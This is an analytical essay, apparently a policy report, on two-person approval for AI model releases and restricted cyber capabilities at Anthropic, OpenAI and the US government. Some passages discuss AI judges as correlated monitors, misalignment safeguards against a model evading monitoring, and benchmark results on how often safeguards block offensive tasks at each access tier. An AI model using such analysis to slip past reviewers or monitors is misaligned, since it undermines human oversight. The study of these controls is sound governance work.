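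Buying models from different companies only partly reduces the risk that they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or design, but also when they were more accurate, whatever their developer or design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

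ρ measures whether reviewers tend to be wrong about the same cases, which is slightly different from whether they choose the same wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ directly for AI judges that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Putting q = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56 into the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two such judges are both wrong, compared with 0.6% for independent judges and 8% for one alone. On a dataset about safety, the same three were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. For that dataset, the formula gives about a 21% chance that two judges are both wrong, compared with 29% for one alone.

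Pairing a leading model with a weaker but less similar one may catch more errors than pairing two leading models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. The six leading models they tested averaged 89% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.44, so two of them would both be wrong about 5.5% of the time. Pairing one with a small model that is right only 66% of the time lowers this to about 4.8%. If the same error rates applied to legitimate requests, however, the mixed pair would refuse about 40% of them, compared with about 16% for the two leading models. Few organisations would accept that many more refusals to reduce missed errors by about 0.7 percentage points.

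Adding more AI judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and expressed their overlap as an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the shortfall. By the same formula, two reviewers with ρ = 0.25 are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's measure, but a majority of human annotators also defined the correct answer, which may favour them.

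A second approver may still be useful even though Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. The panel decided by majority, so weaker judges could outvote a better one, whereas under dual authorisation one refusal is enough to block a request. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions. If any one of them could block a request, they would catch far more harmful requests than a majority vote would, but they would also block every legitimate request that any one of them got wrong.

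None of these tests involved requests to use hacking tools, so the correlations may differ for such requests. The results still give a company reason to prefer one human and one AI reviewer to two AI reviewers, and to avoid having a model review a plan written by a related model. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

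### When a second guard makes things worse

All of this assumes that adding a reviewer cannot do harm. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged a similar assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about the rush to hire more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards can reduce security by creating new ways for the whole system to fail, by encouraging each guard to rely on the others, and by tempting managers to take more risks.

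Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's aircraft-engine example of how redundancy can create new ways to fail. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If an aircraft can fly on any one engine and each engine has a small chance p of failing, the chance of a crash with one engine is p. With two engines, the main danger is that either fails destructively, which has a chance of about 0.8p (2 × 0.4p). With three, the chance is about 1.2p, which is worse than with one.

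Extra guards, like extra engines, can add risk, because each guard has keys and a weapon. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. By contrast, a corrupt approver under a two-of-two rule can't approve anything alone. Sagan's objection still applies when approvers gain more than a veto. For example, an approval package may contain a working exploit or a list of unrepaired flaws, which every additional reader can leak. The objection also applies to a two-of-many rule, where any two members of a large group can approve a request.

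Even well-meaning reviewers can each rely on the other to do the checking. Bunn and Sagan recount how two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was watching a US Army officer's emails to a suspected terrorist. Neither was, and in 2009 the officer killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly effort falls as people are added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with six guards. Two guards are each 60% effective, but together they are 84% effective if their failures are independent. A third guard adds nothing, and five do worse than one. A second guard therefore helps in Sagan's model, but if the two guards' failures are correlated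 at ρ = 0.25, the pair is only 78% effective, barely better than one guard alone.

Bunn thought a gentler decline was more plausible. If each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn added that a larger force can better protect a site against insiders, because it has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its most critical tasks.

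*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a simulation of Sagan's three effects. Only infiltration by insiders was enough on its own to make security fall as the guard force grew. Reliance on others wasted guards, which made infiltration worse because more people had to be hired. The result for reliance depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption, made without data on real guards, that effort levels off well above zero.

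Greater risk-taking is harder to see because the reviewers may be working as well as ever. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joint had two rubber seals. The night before the launch in January 1986, four managers at the booster's manufacturer stopped supporting a postponement after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle was lost. Requiring two signatures could lead to a similar mistake if it encouraged a developer to offer a restricted model to riskier customers, or a security firm to ask for a broader scope. In the 1,000-request example, two correlated reviewers reduce harmful approvals from 1.0 to 0.4. If the organisation accepts riskier business because it has two reviewers, and receives 12.5 harmful requests instead of five, harmful approvals return to 1.0.

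## Deciding whether to release a model, tool or technique

The calculations so far assumed that every reviewer can refuse. When an AI company decides whether to release a model, many people may review it, but usually only one or two of them can stop the release.

### Who decides at the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the procedures they follow for catastrophic risks. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from 8 July. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). At both companies, staff first write an assessment of what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, but the companies differ in who must then agree.

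| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the assessment | Staff experts on each risk | Staff who run the evaluations and plan the safeguards |
| Who advises | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| What the board does | Learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve in one special case | Can review a decision and reverse it |
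| What outsiders see | A redacted report, or in some cases nearly all of it | Published summaries, and more if OpenAI asks them to test or advise |
| Who can change the rules | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice |

Anthropic's written policy requires dual authorisation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must both approve the Risk Report, an assessment that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Together they decide what the company may release based on it. Other people draft the report, so the procedure also separates duties.

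The officer's independence is doubtful. The policy doesn't specify who can dismiss the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. An employee whose chief executive wants a launch can still catch a mistake in the evidence, but will find it harder to resist pressure. The policy also sets out the two-person procedure only for the Risk Report itself. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model before the next report, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the officer has only a general duty to approve "relevant" decisions.

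Anthropic applies a stricter rule when it concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world, but wants to go ahead because rivals' models would impose much of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report. The extra approvals seem justified, because every company in a race can make this argument about its rivals. However, the policy doesn't assign anyone outside management to judge whether the argument played a major role.

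OpenAI sets conditions, instead of adding approvers, for relaxing its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

External reviewers can't block a release at Anthropic. The company must obtain an external review only if a model can automate AI research to a high degree and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In April it also gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision by then, so a critical review would come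 too late to change it, though it could embarrass the company or influence the next decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a consultative role. It can ask for more tests, find the safeguards insufficient and propose a narrower release, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. This arrangement makes one person clearly accountable for the decision and prevents a cautious committee from holding up a harmless model indefinitely. But if the chief executive mistakenly decides to release a model, nobody else has to agree before it goes out.

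OpenAI's board can reverse a release afterwards. That is a real power over a hosted model but useless once the weights are public.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, refers to the same decision procedure. It also lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased model weights. OpenAI's arrangement therefore resembles the Minuteman one, in that several people approve access to the weights while one person decides on release.

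The group's advice also depends on the people who write its reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after a corporate governance body finds the company's safety argument adequate. That body can veto a release, but its review works as a second approval only if the people who want the release don't control the body.

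### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered the model to dozens of organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could repair the flaws first. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this decision responsible but points out that it was voluntary and that little would compel the next developer to do the same.

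Anthropic's policy did not clearly require it either. The policy names four kinds of dangerous capability: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and the list of changes since February does not mention removing one. A Risk Report must cover at least these four capabilities, so Anthropic may include cyberattacks but does not have to. A company can therefore require two signatures without requiring the signers to consider the most pressing danger.

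The case is a weak test of Anthropic's two-person rule. The value of the second signature would be clear only if the officer refused a general release that the chief executive wanted, and nothing public suggests that this happened.

Anthropic chose a limited release rather than releasing the model generally or shelving it. This replaced one large decision with dozens of smaller ones about who should have access, which it could more easily reverse.

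### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Critics alleged that the company then deployed it without all the safeguards its framework requires at that level.

The dispute concerns a few lines in a table. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment here means the model itself might act harmfully, for instance by evading OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had meant the last requirement only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown this ability.

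The framework's text partly supports both sides. The description of the risk, in the column next to the requirement, refers to models evading safeguards "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI. But the requirement itself contains no such condition, and a separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is rated High in any category. The critics' reading seems to fit the wording better, while OpenAI's fits the reason for the requirement.

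OpenAI wrote and interpreted the rule, and also wanted to release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that ambiguous wording can let a developer put deployment ahead of its own safety procedure. A second approver from outside the company could have withheld approval until OpenAI stated in writing what the rule meant, so that the dispute took place before the release.

### GPT-6 Astra

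Astra posed a harder problem for the framework. Under the 2025 text, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards for that level. OpenAI had not specified them when it wrote the text, and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its tighter safeguards to the early results on Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face.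 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out the safeguards the company thought the rating required. By November, security teams were using a version of the model.

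The framework evidently had some force, since OpenAI stopped valuable work while its assessment was still preliminary. But OpenAI defined the standard for Critical models when it already had such a model and wanted to release it. Its chief executive can approve both a change to the rules and the release that depends on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer can propose a change, but the board has to approve it. This extra check is useful because a rule offers little protection against a decision-maker who can rewrite it.

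Outside testing could have supplied evidence that OpenAI did not produce itself, which is part of what a second approver provides. But OpenAI undertook only to have others evaluate the model and remained free to overrule their results, so the testers could only have advised it.

### Anthropic's pause of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

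Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy made some pauses compulsory. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it may also choose to pause in other cases.

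Starting a pause doesn't need two approvals, for the same reason that one person in a control room should be able to stop a test. But Anthropic will lose sales until releases resume, and it will also judge whether the filters have improved enough to resume them. The chief executive and the officer may well judge this honestly, but both work for Anthropic. The pause would be firmer if the Trust or an outside tester also had to agree before releases resumed.

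### The US government as a second approver

The US government began to act as a second approver in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that let federal agencies examine the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before public release. Companies could choose whether to take part.

At almost the same time, the government took a blunter approach with an export-control directive of 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models only days earlier, and it complied by taking them offline for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

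These measures give the government three different powers. A voluntary review gives it time to examine a model and advise on it. The directive was a veto, although it came after the models had been released and already had users. With Sol, the government approved individual customers, so it decided who got access as well as taking part in the release decision.

Officials feared that criminals or hostile states would use such models against critical computer networks. Their concern grew after Anthropic warned that Mythos could find software flaws that attackers might exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. Sacks thought the warning had alarmed people but had some truth in it.

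There is a reasonable case for giving a government this role. Its agencies may know about attacks and weaknesses that a company can't see, and they don't earn money from the launch. Outsiders who run different tests are also more likely to catch an error that the company's staff all share, such as an evaluation that underestimates the model.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risk in it that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. He called the action "about the dumbest thing" the United States could do if it wanted to beat China.

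In the terms used here, Stamos was alleging a false refusal. His argument is strongest for Fable, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos, and it doesn't settle whether the government was right about Mythos. It also relies on a comparison with other companies' models, and Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve arguments of that kind. Such a comparison can show that blocking a model achieves little, but not that the model is safe.

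OpenAI objected more narrowly, saying it did not want government approval of customers to become "the long-term default". It accepted a gradual release because Sol was a marked advance and combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks. But it also considered the model better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and below its own risk threshold.

The government's independence is also open to question. It was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk, and the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Meanwhile, the commerce secretary was discussing Sol's release directly with OpenAI's chief executive. The models may have differed enough to justify treating the two companies differently, but outsiders had no good way to tell, because the government was in a dispute with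 one company while negotiating with both.

### The classified framework of August

Fable 5 returned around the start of July, and in August the administration replaced its improvised arrangements with a framework. The framework is classified, but The Blaze (2026), an opinionated conservative outlet, summarises what three sources told Axios about it. By their account, the government reviews advanced closed models that might threaten national security. It examines each model in a secure environment, and for 30 days the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it. Participation remained voluntary.

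Open-source models are exempt. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, they have the strongest case for being covered, because published weights can't be recalled. The government may have exempted them because it has little control over weights published abroad, but that doesn't explain why it would exempt an American company about to publish its own.

If the government published its tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers would learn what it considers most dangerous. But when the criteria are secret, a company can't prepare an approval package that addresses them and can't easily challenge a refusal. The public also can't tell whether the reviewers examined a model thoroughly or just let the review period expire.

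Under a voluntary 30-day review, a company can presumably release its model once the time is up, even if the reviewers have not responded. AWS's software, by contrast, treats an approver's silence as a refusal. The 30-day limit stops officials from delaying a release indefinitely, but it also rewards a company for submitting a model that is hard to evaluate quickly.

Companies that want early access face a similar uncertainty. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for places in the "trusted partner" programme, whose members can use the most advanced models before the public. It also describes confusion outside the administration about how the programme works. An organisation that the government has left out by mistake will struggle to correct the error if it can't find out the requirements.

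As of August, developers could decline to take part in the scheme's review, but since June they had faced a possible veto by directive. That threat may persuade most large American developers to cooperate, even though the review itself is not binding.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants independent oversight before every release of a dangerous model, and some members of both parties in Congress support this. The group would base the oversight on a safety case, a structured argument used in the aviation and energy industries. The developer explains why the system is safe enough for a particular use, gives the evidence, and lists its assumptions and remaining doubts. A safety case would be a good basis for approval because it gives a reviewer specific claims to test. The group concedes that a safety case does nothing about dangerous knowledge that spreads independently of a developer's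 release decision, for example through published research.

### Withholding a technique

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and also whether to reveal any new attack technique the model discovers. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced the second decision in December.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on 5 December 2026. The two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

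Dual authorisation would require both companies to agree before either published. Without a binding agreement, either can reveal the methods alone. Each additional discoverer makes secrecy weaker, and two companies finding such weaknesses separately suggests that a third could. Withholding the methods probably allows time to replace the affected algorithms, but it can't be a permanent solution.

Security researchers have long handled ordinary software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has repaired it. Some makers abused their influence over the timing by delaying repairs indefinitely, and some threatened to sue. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes how researchers responded by setting deadlines. Google's Project Zero gives a maker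 90 days to issue a repair, then waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90.

A deadline lets the maker delay a release but not block it, much as the 30-day limit does for the government's review. This suits a flaw in one company's product. A weakness in a widely used algorithm is harder to handle, because many organisations have to replace the algorithm and no single maker can do it for them. A fixed 90-day deadline could expose organisations that had not finished, but without a deadline some might never start.

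### Publishing offensive AI agents

University researchers usually decide for themselves whether to publish AI agents that break into computers. Happe and Cito examined 16 papers describing 15 prototypes of such agents. The papers included some discussion of ethics for 13 of the prototypes, and the researchers released code or other materials for 10. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

The usual argument for publication is that attackers will have such tools anyway, so defenders need to prepare. Penetration testing is also expensive, and a free agent could help organisations that can't afford a human tester. Cybench, which presents a set of hacking tasks for AI models, adds that other researchers can't check a result or build on it without the code. But a group led by Richard Fang withheld the detailed steps for its website-attacking agents because it thought the harm from releasing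 them would outweigh the benefit.

Both sides have serious arguments, but the researchers who made them were judging their own work. Happe and Cito found signs that this can cause problems. One paper reported that its system enabled AI models to complete a multistage attack in five of ten test networks, but its ethics section played down the danger on the grounds that the system had only five exploits. An independent reviewer could have asked how both statements could be true. More than half of the papers described a sealed-off test environment as a precaution. This mainly protects the researchers' own machines during the experiment and does not affect what other people do with the code afterwards.

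Happe and Cito lean towards publication. They compare AI agents to the general hacking tools that security professionals have long shared openly, and prefer to manage the added danger by keeping a human in control of the agent. Their position shows how hard it is to find a neutral judge, since they had written or co-written three of the papers they assessed and had released the full code each time. Human control would also be no safeguard if the human were a criminal who had downloaded the agent.

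A year later, considering more capable models, the same two researchers and a third colleague gave more weight to restraint. Happe and colleagues suggest following the example of biology, where institutions give special scrutiny to research that others could misuse. Before the creators of a new offensive system publish it, an institutional review board with a specific mandate could assess how it might spread. Happe and colleagues would not allow open publication of a research model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself.

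Such a board would be a true second approver if it could refuse. It would need members who understand hacking, since someone who normally protects volunteers in medical studies may not recognise a dangerous agent. It could also rely less on practical obstacles to misuse than a review board in biology can. A computer and access to a model are enough to run a downloaded attack agent, while anyone trying to use a paper on a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory.

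Governments have tried to control the spread of hacking tools, with mixed results. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to the list of items they control. Security researchers and companies protested that the wording would hinder routine work, such as telling a colleague in another country about a flaw. The United States declined to implement the wording as written, and the members later narrowed it. A review board that had to approve every script a student wrote would probably meet the same resistance. A board that reviewed only agents able to carry out a whole attack on their own would have far fewer cases and could spend longer on each.

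## Deciding who may use a restricted capability

Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview. Its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partner organisations and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the scheme in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These included power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which also repeats a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access. Organisations outside the scheme spent two months lobbying for places, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

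On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explains that the company merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had loosened the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security teams.

### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the merged programme's three tiers to applicants. All three include the Mythos models, and the tier determines how much security work the safeguards let a customer do with those models.

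| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing as well | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
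| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Suppose the security firm from the earlier example applies so that it can test the power company. Defense Access doesn't cover penetration testing, so the firm needs at least Red Team Access. An administrator of its Anthropic account has to submit the application. The application must give the firm's legal name, address and registration number and describe its work.

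The firm must then prove that it does security testing. An established firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

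These requirements make it harder to pass off a shell company as a testing firm, but they measure competence better than honesty, since a criminal can also find a flaw and be credited for it. The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and uses logins that resist phishing, but a dishonest applicant could attest to all of this falsely.

Red Team Access alone would not let the firm test the power company. By default, the programme covers only work on a customer's own systems. The firm needs separate approval to work for clients, and getting it takes about a week. The firm has to explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name the company officer who signs off. Anthropic approves each service rather than each client, so one approval could cover tests of many power companies.

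The firm would probably need Specialized Access to test the equipment that opens and closes breakers. It would have to show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents it from doing. The US government could be valuable in the review because its agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Its involvement also means that a firm testing a European grid depends partly on American officials for its tools.

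An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons an organisation might be refused access, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the customer to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. This helps an honest firm that sent the wrong certificate, but it also lets a dishonest firm make a false application more convincing, so reviewers need to see the earlier applications.

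Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. There is a case for this rule, because someone who works alone has no colleague to notice misuse and no administrator to remove them. But some good bug hunters work alone, and they are all excluded whatever their records. Individuals can apply for Defense Access with a government identity document and, if Anthropic asks, a live photograph.

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without reapproval for the models they already used. Cutting them off mid-repair could have done harm, and Anthropic had worked with the US government before the June expansion. But a customer's owners, staff and security can change in six months. Anthropic could have let members keep working while setting a deadline for each to pass the new review.

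### What the safeguards stop at each tier

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which is built around whole attack scenarios instead of isolated tasks. At each tier, the model attempted ten challenges five times each, for a total of 50 trials.

| Access | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials in which the model succeeded |
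|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access, and 68% of the time with Red Team Access. The safeguards at the Red Team tier therefore made no measurable difference on these challenges, and the 16 failures reflect the limits of the model.

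The access decision therefore matters much more at the upper tiers. Suppose that reviewers admit 20% of dishonest applicants, an invented figure, and that everyone they admit tries one of these challenges once. With Defense Access, 20% × 8%, or 1.6%, of dishonest applicants would succeed. With Red Team Access, 20% × 68%, or 13.6%, would. To bring that down to 1.6%, reviewers would have to admit only about 2.4% of dishonest applicants instead of 20%.

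Fifty trials on ten challenges give only rough percentages. A real attacker would also try more than once and disguise the requests, so Defense Access may protect less well than the test suggests. The Red Team tier, however, keeps some protection that the test didn't capture, as Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks still apply to deploying ransomware and to testing high-risk safety systems.

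Anthropic also keeps customers' data by default so that it can look for misuse. Its staff can review requests that automated checks have flagged, and can then narrow or withdraw access. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine.

According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic takes the results as a sign that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. That seems reasonable for Defense Access. For Red Team Access, the results mainly show that the safeguards don't hinder honest testers, but the same safeguards wouldn't hinder dishonest testers either.

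### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI called its programme Trusted Access for Cyber before renaming it Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrated the programme's access levels with one published flaw. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote a demonstration exploit but declined to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, ran the exploit against the server.

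Daybreak now has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks on a customer's systems. As at Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, although OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable of the specialised models, requires separate approval in addition to Red access. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee a place.

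Any employee can start a company's application, but an enterprise administrator must approve and submit it. When an engineer starts the application, two people at the company have therefore considered it before OpenAI sees it. This should stop an employee from getting attack tools in the company's name without its knowledge. It offers less protection against a dishonest administrator or a thief with an administrator's account, because OpenAI does not require someone else to start the application.

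Anthropic also relies on the administrator, who submits the application and, on most products, later assigns access to users. Neither company requires a second person at the customer to approve that assignment. A customer that wants dual authorisation here has to set it up itself, for instance with the kind of approval software that Amazon and Google offer their customers.

The security firm would also need to ask OpenAI whether it may use Daybreak for client work. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it also limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to outside customers. A paid test of the power company's systems seems to meet the first rule but might break the second.

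### How many people review an application

Neither company tells applicants how many people review a request. OpenAI says only that it reviews requests before enabling access and that approval isn't automatic. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants and its target waiting times, but doesn't say whether one employee can approve an application alone. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic evaluates existing members "automatically" for newer models, which could mean that members don't have to apply again or that software makes the decision.

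Specialized Access involves at least two institutions, but Anthropic's description of it as "in collaboration with the US government" doesn't make clear whether officials can refuse an applicant. If they can't, the tier does not have dual authorisation.

The companies also don't tell applicants what share of requests they refuse or how often they later withdraw access for misuse. These figures would be more informative than the number of reviewers. Given the tier test, a second reviewer would be most useful for Red Team applications, where the safeguards do little to correct a mistaken approval. A single reviewer is easier to justify for Defense Access, which Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

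### Who logs in, and for what job

A developer grants access to an organisation but knows little about most of the people who will use the capability there. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group had gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Unauthorised users could gain access through a customer's contractors in a similar way.

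Approval also applies to an account and to broad kinds of work. In September, under its older programme, Anthropic loosened the safeguards on one account for the uses the customer had described, according to an email the customer made public, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The new programme still doesn't require Anthropic to approve each job. It asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises every test in advance, so it leaves the approval of a particular target to the customer.

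The customer also decides which people get access. At Anthropic's upper tiers, the customer's administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, and every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 people. If the customer exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. These rules restrict how far access can spread, but they leave the customer to check each new member. Anthropic verifies the identity of an independent researcher who wants the lowest tier, but for a tester on a 75-person red team it may have only the employer's promise to do background checks.

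On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so an accountant gets the same loosened safeguards as the security staff. Larger customers can limit it to particular roles or workspaces. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default and advises customers to enable it only for the roles that need it. In OpenAI's coding app, an approved user must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. This prevents accidental use, but a user who intends harm can still switch it on.

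*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a stricter aim, calling for identity checks, logs and revocable access so that every use of the most capable systems is traceable to an accountable party. If that party is a company, investigators still have to find out which employee typed the request, and shared credentials make that harder. One reason for hope is that the upper tiers in Anthropic's developer console work only after the customer turns off API keys, the long strings that programs use in place of a login and that colleagues can easily share.

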